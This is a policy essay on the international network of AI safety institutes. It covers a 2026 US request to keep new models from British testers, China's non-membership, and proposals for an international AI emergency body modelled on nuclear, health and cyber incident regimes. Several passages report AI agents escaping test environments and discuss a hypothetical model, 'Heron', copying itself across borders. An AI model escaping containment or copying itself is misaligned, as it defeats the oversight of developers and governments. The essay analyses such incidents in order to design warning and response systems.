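Yet the United States stayed in the network, probably because the Action Plan told officials to support approaches that promoted innovation and American values. The US centre later took its stated aims in the network from that passage. A forum that writes voluntary testing guidance suits those aims. The international emergency body, with its audits and penalties, is the sort of institution that Kratsios rejected.

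The American position allows some cooperation. In 2026 the United States proposed that it and China warn each other about AI incidents. It seems willing to accept arrangements between governments when its own security is at stake, provided that no international body has authority over it. Of the Venice proposals, a contingency plan might meet those conditions, but the international emergency body almost certainly would not.

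Governments settled on voluntary institutes while Biden was president, so American hostility cannot explain the original choice. The other nine members could still have gone further by themselves after the United States turned hostile. Although CSIS found that nearly all the developers of the largest models were American, the EU has shown that a government can regulate foreign companies that want to sell in its market. An emergency plan does not depend on where the developer is, so the nine could have agreed on how to help each other after a case like the Medicare breach in Australia, whatever the American position.

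### Why are even the easy measures missing?

None of these reasons is a good explanation for the lack of contact points, incident reports and a contingency plan. These measures need little science, and governments could set them up quickly and cheaply without revealing much.

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a simpler answer, that governments rarely cooperate on a danger until the harm from doing nothing is too obvious to ignore. In their view, AI was still a peripheral concern for most decision-makers in March 2026. A minister can open an institute and announce its results within a year, but gets no credit for an emergency plan before an emergency, because until then the plan has no visible benefit.

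The events of that year fit this explanation quite well. After AI agents escaped from test environments over the summer, three American agencies moved further in a few weeks than the network's members had in two years. But the American government turned to its own agencies and to direct talks with Beijing rather than to the network, so a crisis may produce cooperation that isn't centred on an existing group of institutes.

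### Were national institutes the right first step?

The Venice scientists called the summits and the institutes "promising initial steps", and they wanted domestic authorities to exist before an international plan. This order makes sense because an international body made up of countries without expertise would have to believe whatever AI companies told it.

The Atlantic Council called the Seoul Statement of Intent a "necessary first step", and the British government hoped its institute would lay the foundations for international governance. Roberts and colleagues concluded that strengthening the existing, loosely connected institutions was more realistic than replacing them.

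This view has some historical support. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, governments respond best to a crisis when they can build on existing institutions, experts and monitoring. For example, the Financial Stability Forum, a group of officials that had been meeting since 1999, did not prevent the financial crisis of 2007–08, but governments were able to turn it into the Financial Stability Board afterwards.

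This justifies starting with the institutes, but not stopping there. The network's members also described their four priorities as "a first step". Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give their institutes formal duties in a crisis, the money to carry them out, and conditions agreed in advance that would trigger a response. Most institutes still advise and test, much as they did in 2024. If they go another three years without new powers, it will be hard to keep describing them as a first step.

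### Did the network displace something stronger?

A harsher view is that voluntary institutes let governments look busy while avoiding real obligations. Mian's evidence gives this some support. When Tracey Crouch, a Conservative MP, asked whether Britain might miss its chance to regulate, he replied that the most urgent task was to build the capability to assess models before release. He offered the institute in answer to a question about regulation, though he did not say that it made a law unnecessary.

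The companies' enthusiasm also looks suspicious. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter asking Congress to establish the US centre in law. An earlier letter from leading AI companies had praised it as a place to develop "voluntary standards". A company would want such an institute if it hoped to avoid binding rules, but also if it sincerely wanted better tests. The letters do not show which motive mattered more.

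However, stronger measures have gone ahead alongside the network. The EU brought its AI Act into force, and its AI Office is both a regulator and a member of the network. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) found in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the UN's forum was making progress. Their discussion produced broad agreement that independent evaluation should extend beyond the institutes. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the UN could constrain powerful states or companies, but the network did not cause that weakness.

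The network may still have taken time that its few experts could have spent on emergency planning, though nobody has measured this. Showing that it displaced something stronger would require finding a serious proposal that governments gave up because they had the network. Sunak's watchdog is the best candidate, but he seems to have abandoned it about six months before the network was even an ambition.

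## What happens to the network when governments disagree?

Because the network requires so little of its members, they can disagree seriously without breaking its rules, but they also have no way to settle disagreements through it. In September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked American developers not to give new models to the UK institute until American officials had tested them. Britain was the network's coordinator at the time, and the United States was a member. A British minister's lobbying reportedly ended the dispute in October. China, whose disagreements with the United States are much deeper, has never been a member of the network.

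### How Britain lost access to new models

By the summer of 2026, the American government had begun to decide who could use the most capable American models. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the government temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

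| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 without British testing |
| The same week | The UK institute tests OpenAI's Astra |
| 22 September | Anthropic and OpenAI launch three more models |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision |

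*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model Anthropic had released without submitting it to the UK institute. The company said that only some American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad. One outside evaluator, the American non-profit METR (2026), did get early access and had ten business days to test the model's ability to do AI research.

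British testers could still use a version of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which went on general release with stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. But if Fable refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn only that the safeguard worked. A government most needs to know what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguard or stole the model.

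The date of the White House's request is uncertain. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the request prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, which would put it before 1 September. Yet the UK institute tested Astra that same week. Perhaps American officials had already finished with Astra, or the request did not yet cover OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the companies withheld the models they launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026) suggests in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that they did, but neither company had confirmed it.

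Butcher calls the request an order, while Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House asked. A company can legally refuse a request, but Anthropic had good reason to comply because the government had cut off its foreign customers only three months earlier.

### Were the American reasons good ones?

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a senior official told Politico the request was meant to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared them with partners. The official also said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

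The first reason has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws threatens anyone who has not yet fixed them, so early access gives American operators a head start on repairs. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, and delaying the UK institute leaves them exposed for longer. It is also hard to see how testing by a close ally would endanger American systems, unless officials feared that someone would steal the model from the British.

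The second reason concerns ownership rather than security, and it would justify keeping any American model from any partner for as long as the White House liked. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. Outsiders therefore could not judge how long a review should take.

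### What could the network have done?

The network could have done very little. Its founding texts do not cover access to unreleased models, because each institute arranges that with the companies, and they contain no procedure for complaints. The American government therefore broke no promise to the network, and Britain, as coordinator, had no provision to invoke.

A duty to share test results would have helped only a little. The US centre could have tested Mythos 5.1 and sent Britain its scores, but British officials would have had to trust results they could not repeat. The network's joint exercises had shown how much a score depends on the tester's settings.

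A duty to consult would have been more useful. Members could have agreed that any government wanting to delay another's tests must say so in advance, give its reasons and name an end date. The United States could still have reviewed Mythos 5.1 first, but Britain would have known when its turn was coming and could have warned the operators of its critical systems in the meantime. Such a rule would reveal no secrets and place little burden on members, though a government could still name a distant date.

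Britain might also have protected itself by law. Matt Clifford had warned MPs in 2023 that companies could walk away from their voluntary agreements, and in 2026 one company did so with its own government's encouragement. The European Commission is in a stronger position, since it can evaluate models on the EU market whatever the White House prefers. But such a law works when a developer wants customers where it applies. The Commission could not have used its power to evaluate Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations.

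### Why did the White House reverse its decision?

According to Butcher's account of the Telegraph report, the Trump administration restored the UK institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The story comes from one newspaper. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions about it, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The reversal allowed the companies to share their models but did not require them to.

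If the report is right, the dispute ended 17 days after it became public. The obvious explanation is that Britain matters to Washington as an ally and has an institute whose tests American companies find useful. Narayan may also have asked at a good moment, if the White House was changing its mind about safety more generally. Two days before the Telegraph's report, the White House's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

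The quick reversal is a good sign for relations between the two governments. It is less reassuring for the network, because both the original decision and its reversal were informal, and another official could make the original decision again. A smaller member such as Kenya, which has no comparable institute to offer and no intelligence alliance with the United States, might also have waited much longer.

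Seventeen days was not quick by the standards of AI testing either. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, Britain waited 40 days, nearly three times as long as METR had needed with the model. Customers were already using it by then, so any agreement in October would have come too late for the institute to look for problems before release, as it usually does.

The two governments still disagreed about regulation. Trump signed the voluntary accord with the heads of AI companies on 29 September, and Narayan was due to argue in a London speech on 12 October that those companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

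### What became of the US centre?

The US centre did not make the request, although it is the American member of the network. It is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Its name and stated task have changed since it became the network's first chair in 2024.

| Period | Name | Main stated task |
|---|---|---|
| Until June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Testing advanced models and writing guidance on safety |
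| June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Acting as industry's main contact in government for testing, and helping to develop voluntary standards |
| Since autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Much the same, with "SI" in place of "AI" |

The first change was the more important one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it on 3 June 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, reported that the centre kept its work on security and its voluntary agreements with developers. By March 2026, NIST's list of the centre's focus areas included the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, and the protection of American AI from adversaries, but not "safety" (NIST,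 2026).

The second change followed an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the order would replace the term "artificial intelligence", and federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in everything except legal texts. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term, which therefore includes programs that recommend films. Researchers, however, normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field.

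Agencies have applied the order unevenly. Giella found both terms on the same State Department page, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "AI". This could cause trouble between governments. If an American official offered a partner an agreement on "super intelligence", the partner might think it covered only future systems that outperform people, when the official meant any AI.

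The centre still has a technical job under its latest name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary contact for testing and research on commercial systems, in nearly the same words as in 2025. NIST's list of updates includes a project that the centre, then still called CAISI, carried out with the UK institute. The list also includes draft guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps people do things they could not do otherwise. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The network had left uplift out of its own guide in July.

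The centre's independence from the White House is more doubtful. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. One of them heads the office that asked companies to withhold models from the network's British member.

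A White House official said the move was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That may be true, and the move could even help the network by bringing people who understand testing closer to those who decide who gets a model. But foreign institutes may no longer be able to treat the centre as a technical partner. If its leaders work for the White House, an American engineer may need political approval for a joint test that two laboratories could once have arranged between themselves.

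### Britain and Canada

On 13 October, two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- developing compatible security standards that each country can recognise
- sharing more information, with sensitive reports going through the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance
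- holding regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them

This goes further than the network's texts because it specifies a route for sensitive information, which the network's members have never agreed on. Britain and Canada could do this because they already had one. The work on standards also resembles the mutual recognition that the Venice scientists wanted, though on a small scale and for security practices instead of safety cases. The two governments will still only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

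The announcement does not mention the network, to which both countries belong. Pairs of institutes can evidently keep working together during a dispute elsewhere, and they may find it easier to agree than all ten members do. But pairs are a poor substitute for the network, because ten members make 45 possible pairs, and those without an existing alliance would find it hardest to reach agreements like this one. Canada's institute has good researchers, but it cannot replace what Britain lost in September because it cannot give anyone access to an unreleased American model.

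### Why is China not a member?

China's government signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Chinese scientists helped write the Venice statement, yet no Chinese body belongs to the network. China has been absent since the smaller Bletchley meeting on testing. The governments at that meeting later met in Seoul and endorsed the plan for a network. Chinese officials joined only the ministers' meeting the next day.

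Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence" and quoted Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, on the need for coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners". Membership probably depended on being one of those allies or partners. The founders admitted Kenya, which, like China, was not in the Seoul group, so they could have admitted China if they had wanted to. The United States was then restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and probably did not want to share testing methods with it.

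In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese institutions presented their own counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It was set up mainly to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes, and less to test models. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who all took part in the Venice dialogue. Foreign institutes could therefore talk to the Chinese side of the Venice consensus through the association, but it is not clear that it can commit the Chinese government to anything.

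Known contact is mostly between individuals, such as the Chinese researchers and institute staff who contributed to the Singapore Consensus. China also nominated an expert to the advisory panel of Yoshua Bengio's international scientific report, whose secretariat was at the UK institute. No Chinese team took part in the network's three joint tests. The United States has proposed an incident channel to China, but it would connect the two governments rather than their testers.

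The US centre studies Chinese models without Chinese help. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, and its more recent updates cover two models from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. It can do this because both developers let anyone download their models. But Chinese officials have little reason to trust results from a centre that lists competition with China among its concerns. A joint test would give both sides a chance to find mistakes.

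### Should the network admit China?

One reason to admit China is that it has some of the world's leading developers, and a model that anyone can download can cause harm in any member's territory. If a Chinese model helped someone attack a Japanese power company, Japanese officials would want to speak to people who had already tested it. The Venice scientists' plan to compare countries' safety standards also makes little sense if China and the United States measure different things. Much of the network's work is not secret either. One exercise used school arithmetic and a model that Chinese testers could download themselves, so they would have learned nothing dangerous from taking part.

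The main objection to admitting a Chinese team is that some of the network's other work is secret. Members are reluctant to share their most sensitive testing methods even with each other, and they would probably share less if a Chinese team joined. That might weaken their existing cooperation.

The United States would also object. Because the network normally acts by consensus, the US centre could block China's admission, and would probably leave if it failed to. The other members would be worse off with China but without the United States, because American companies build most of the models these members want to test before release.

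The objection that the Chinese association is not a proper AI safety institute is weaker, because some of the founding members did not have one either. China might not want to join anyway. In July 2025 its premier proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. China would help to shape that organisation from the start, instead of joining a group that the United States founded.

Full membership therefore looks both unlikely and unwise for now. The objections to inviting a Chinese team to a single exercise on downloadable models, optional for members, are much weaker. Singapore would be a natural host, since it has led much of the network's testing and has brought Chinese and Western researchers together before. The teams would exchange only code, prompts and scores. If their results differed, they could look for the cause in their logs, as the American, British and Singaporean teams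 did in 2024.

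## Could the network become the body that Venice asked for?

The network could do part of the job. Its members could agree to warn each other about AI incidents without signing a treaty, and they have the technical staff to interpret the warnings. They could not audit other countries' regulations or ensure that states adopt preparedness measures, because most of the institutes lack the authority to do this even at home. Since September 2026, governments and scientists have proposed several other ways to create a body with some of these powers.

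### What are people asking for?

Governments made the proposal closest to the Venice scientists' own. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), endorsed by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they asked for mandatory testing before release and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to consider creating a body that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

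The call's proposal to convene states at a threshold is much like the international emergency body in the Venice statement, whether or not the signatories had read that statement. It is a weak tripwire, since the states would only have to meet. The leaders of Australia, Canada and Singapore signed, as did the president of the European Commission, so at least four of the network's ten members are now willing to consider such a body. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed when the call came out.

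The open letter of 13 October, from around 400 scientists in 34 countries, is narrower. The scientists were responding to that summer's escapes and concentrated on models capable of cyberattacks. They proposed an international body to set containment standards (rules for keeping a model inside its test environment) and maintain a registry of incidents. Reuters reported that they wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, and to adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for the new body.

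News accounts of the letter mention no safety cases, tripwires or contingency plan, but the letter goes further than the Venice statement on incident reporting. The Venice scientists left reporting to national authorities, which would then coordinate with each other. The October signatories wanted reports to go to the international body and eventually to the public, according to Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. That would prevent a national authority from holding up a warning because it was slow or wanted to protect a company.

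The accounts differ on which incidents the registry would include. Reuters mentions "significant" ones, while Riehl writes that the body should hear about every containment failure. If there really were hundreds or thousands of escapes that summer, recording them all would take a much larger staff.

In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, had made a different request. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wanted companies and governments to have the option of slowing down, since each is under pressure not to do so alone, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, added that this works only if it is international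 and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

A serious contingency plan would probably need the same tools. If several companies' models turned out to share a dangerous flaw, states might want all those companies to stop training for a week, and each state would want proof that the others' companies had stopped. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposing to halt dangerous advances until development can continue safely. That would be closer to the long-term regime in the Venice statement than to its emergency body.

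### Nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. On 26 September states adopted two conventions in Vienna, and the first came into force a month later.

Under the notification convention, the state where an accident happens must immediately tell any country the accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA. It must say what happened, when and where, and then keep sending information that helps others limit the harm. Each state must name a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

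The assistance convention covers what happens next. A state can ask others for help, and they must answer promptly but may refuse. The state that asked stays in charge of the work on its own territory. The convention also has rules on who pays and on legal claims against the helpers. The invented escape of Heron raised these same questions, and the Venice scientists left most of them open.

States agreed quickly partly because the IAEA already existed and had published voluntary guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985, which negotiators could work from. The conventions also require little of states, since neither tells a state how to run its reactors. States did not adopt an international convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, with no penalties. If AI follows the same pattern, states could agree on warnings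 years before they agree on anything like the safety assurance framework.

### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, include a practical way to define an incident. Officials who learn of an urgent event have 48 hours to assess it, using four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of it spreading abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours.

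The tests in an AI version might be whether a model acted outside its instructions, whether it entered someone else's systems, whether people in another country are exposed, and whether other models may have the same weakness. The Medicare breach would have met at least two of these tests, even though it did little direct harm.

States have not always followed the health regulations. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the regulations allow 24 hours for a first reply. The WHO cannot fine a state, and it needs a state's permission to send in inspectors.

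A state can also suffer for reporting promptly. When South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. If a government reported an escaped model, other countries might similarly close their markets to that country's AI developers. The Venice scientists wanted to use the threat of closing markets against states that ignored safety standards, but states would send fewer warnings if they faced the same threat for reporting honestly.

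Under the regulations, the WHO can act on unofficial reports and ask the state concerned to confirm them, which is a useful safeguard. An AI body could do the same with reports from hacked companies or a developer's own staff.

### Computer emergencies

Computer security teams cooperate without a treaty. In November 1988 a program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Teams in other organisations and countries followed, and in 1990 some of them founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). It now has hundreds of members, including government, company and university teams.

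FIRST cannot order anyone to do anything. To join, a new team needs existing members to vouch for it. Teams label sensitive messages with a colour that shows how widely the recipient may share them. The labels range from red, which limits a message to its named recipients, to clear, which lets anyone see it. An AI safety institute could use the same labels to warn a partner about a model without letting the details spread.

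In 2009, volunteers from security companies, research groups and the organisations that manage web addresses largely stopped the Conficker worm's creators from controlling the computers it had infected. Those computers looked for new instructions at web addresses that the worm generated, eventually tens of thousands a day. The volunteers worked out the addresses in advance and blocked most of them, across more than 100 countries' domains. Millions of computers stayed infected, however, because nobody could make their owners clean them.

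Voluntary cooperation does not escape politics, either. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls.

### Where these comparisons break down

An AI warning system would depend more on developers' honesty than the nuclear warning system depends on states' honesty. Sweden detected the fallout from Chernobyl without Soviet help, but if an AI agent attacks a government's computers, the government may see only an ordinary hack.

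Copies of a model can also travel much faster than fallout or a virus. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and has a connection that carries 10¹⁰ bits per second. Copying it takes

8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. A 24-hour deadline is more than 100 times as long. For an escape like this, the developer would have to call the cloud company first and the government second.

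A reactor is in one country, so it is clear which state must give the warning. In the Heron case, the developer, the victim and the copies were in three different countries. A model that anyone can download may have no identifiable operator. It would be safer to require the warning from whichever government learns of the incident first.

The most worrying difference may be that nobody wants fallout, but many governments would like a copy of a rival's best model. If an unreleased American model copied itself to computers in another country, officials there might prefer to keep it and say nothing. None of the three precedents deals with this. Under an AI agreement, states would need to promise to delete such copies, and they could not easily check that others had done so.

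### Three routes

| Route | Legal step | Who would join | First 48 hours of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the network emergency tasks | A new joint statement, and permission at home for each institute to share warnings | The ten members, or those that opt in | Warn members, test the model, advise governments |
| Create a new body | A charter for voluntary work, a treaty for binding duties | Perhaps the governments behind the September call, with the United States doubtful | Take reports directly from companies, call governments together |
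| Use the UN or the G20 | UN: a resolution for a forum, a treaty for duties. G20: an agreement between leaders | Almost every state in the UN; the largest economies in the G20 | UN: a Security Council meeting. G20: calls between leaders' offices |

#### The network

This route is the quickest, because members could adopt an emergency role by consensus or let willing members opt in. If Heron escaped, country A's institute would warn the others within hours. Testers in several countries could run the model to find out how it copies itself and what it is likely to attack. Country C's institute would pass the findings to whichever agency could order the cloud company to act. The institutes would give better advice than almost anyone else could, but they could not order the company to act themselves.

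The institutes would also need people on call. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff, or a sixth to a quarter of the staff at a typical institute in late 2024. If institutes in London, Washington and Singapore each covered eight hours a day, each would need about two.

Singapore has already proposed something that would suit the network. On 28 October its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of serious AI failures and near-misses, including those that users notice but developers miss. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), the countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to record, and then on a secure way to exchange the reports. Singapore belongs to the network, but Wong made his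 proposal at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway. The hosts promised talks between experts, but they set no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

#### A new body

Canada is the main advocate of this route. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had discussed an AI safety organisation with his counterparts abroad (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). His "technology stability board" would regulate the testing and release of models and receive incident reports. On 3 December he told reporters that the board had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

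The name of Solomon's board recalls the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created in 2009 without a treaty. Its recommendations are not binding, but it has influence because its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators that can impose the recommendations on banks at home. Few countries have an equivalent regulator for AI. Solomon's board could take incident reports under a simple charter, but it could regulate the release of models only if governments passed laws or signed a treaty to back it.

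A treaty could start with a few states. The nuclear notification convention needed only three to come into force. Canada, Finland and Singapore, for example, could begin with a duty to warn and help each other. Without the United States, they would get less information from the leading developers, but they could still agree on how to shut down copies of an AI model running in their own data centres.

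#### The United Nations

The UN has the widest reach, which matters because an escaped model could run on rented computers almost anywhere. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) notes that 118 countries have no part in other international initiatives on AI governance. The UN's new dialogue includes them, but the General Assembly designed it for two days of discussion a year, not negotiation. It has no new money from the UN's regular budget. The next session is in May 2027.

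The first session of the UN's dialogue on AI, in Geneva in July 2026, brought together 170 countries. *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, by Finlay and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora (2026), recommends steps that the UN could take immediately, including a common baseline for safety built from existing frameworks, a formal channel between the UN's scientific panel and its diplomats, and a fund to help poorer countries take part. These steps are sensible, but they would not help during an incident. The Security Council could meet within hours, but the United States or China could veto any decision.

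The UN would be more useful as the host of a short notification treaty. WHO members made such agreements easier in health by allowing their assembly to adopt regulations that bind every member that does not object in time. No UN body has that power over AI, so each state would have to join the treaty separately. The United States probably would not join, because it opposes international control of AI.

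#### The G20

Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, prefers that forum of large economies, which includes both the United States and China. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them: people must be able to see when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The UK institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

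Two of the guardrails overlap with the Venice proposals on incident reporting and independent audits. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), the prime minister suggested that the experts could work inside the companies. He offered the UK institute's help to other countries but did not propose an emergency body or a role for the network that Britain coordinates.

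Burnham wants an agreement by the summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might need to act sooner. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he also told MPs that international principles should come before a British AI law. Other governments could say the same about their own laws, and then there would be no national powers to coordinate. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Those two countries seem most likely to accept a promise to exchange warnings, because they have already discussed a channel of their own.

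The routes can be combined. The network could begin exchanging warnings now, while Britain uses the G20 to seek a wider agreement. Duties that require inspections or penalties would have to wait for a treaty.

### Would emergency tasks damage the network?

The institutes' joint tests work because officials can argue about settings without blaming each other. If a test result could trigger a shutdown, a government might contest results that hurt its companies. To protect the testing, members could keep it separate from emergency work, for example by having their national computer emergency teams take emergency calls and ask the institutes for advice. American aviation has a similar separation. Since 1976, pilots have sent confidential reports of mistakes to NASA because they might not trust the regulator, which can suspend their licences.

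Another danger is that the United States would leave the network. The network would then lose some of its best testers, and its members might lose access to unreleased models. This danger is real if members impose duties on each other, but much smaller if the work is optional. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, might not join an optional scheme, but the members who did would keep everything they have now.

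Companies might also share less information if they expected foreign governments to see it. They are already cautious. Byrne complained, for example, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Aviation again offers a partial answer. The American regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Governments could offer AI companies similar protection for prompt reports, except where a company had been reckless. They could also make reporting compulsory.

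### Are existing law and better engineering enough?

The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thinks that the AI Act is sufficient, but European law does not require the EU to warn other governments. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, raises a stronger objection, arguing that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk.

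LeCun may well be right about the causes. In some cases developers had not properly secured their test environments, and better containment would have prevented those escapes more easily than any international body could. But Chernobyl was also partly an engineering failure, in a reactor with a badly flawed design, and its fallout still crossed borders. Engineers can also learn from other people's failures only if somebody reports them. LeCun's argument therefore weakens the case for slowing AI down or for a long-term global regime much more than the case for warnings and shared incident reports, which would be useful even if every incident had an ordinary cause.

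### Does there have to be a crisis first?

Events since March 2026 partly support the view of Wilkinson and colleagues that fast progress may have to wait for a crisis. Leaders of 21 countries called for action only after models had escaped. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. So far, these events have led to proposals and talks but no new institution.

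The precedents suggest that a crisis is not enough by itself. After Chernobyl, states adopted two conventions in five months, but they already had an agency and written guidelines. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left the rules for sharing pathogen samples to a later annex. Preparation was not the only difference, since the pandemic agreement was more ambitious and affected more commercial interests.

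The network's members could draft a list of contacts, a reporting form, and rules on who takes charge and who pays. Governments could adopt these later in whatever body they choose. The IAEA's guidelines served the same purpose for nuclear accidents. Members could also test the draft in a 48-hour drill in which an imaginary model escapes from one of their countries and turns up in several others. They would learn which institutes can reach somebody with the power to shut down a data centre, and how long that takes at a weekend.
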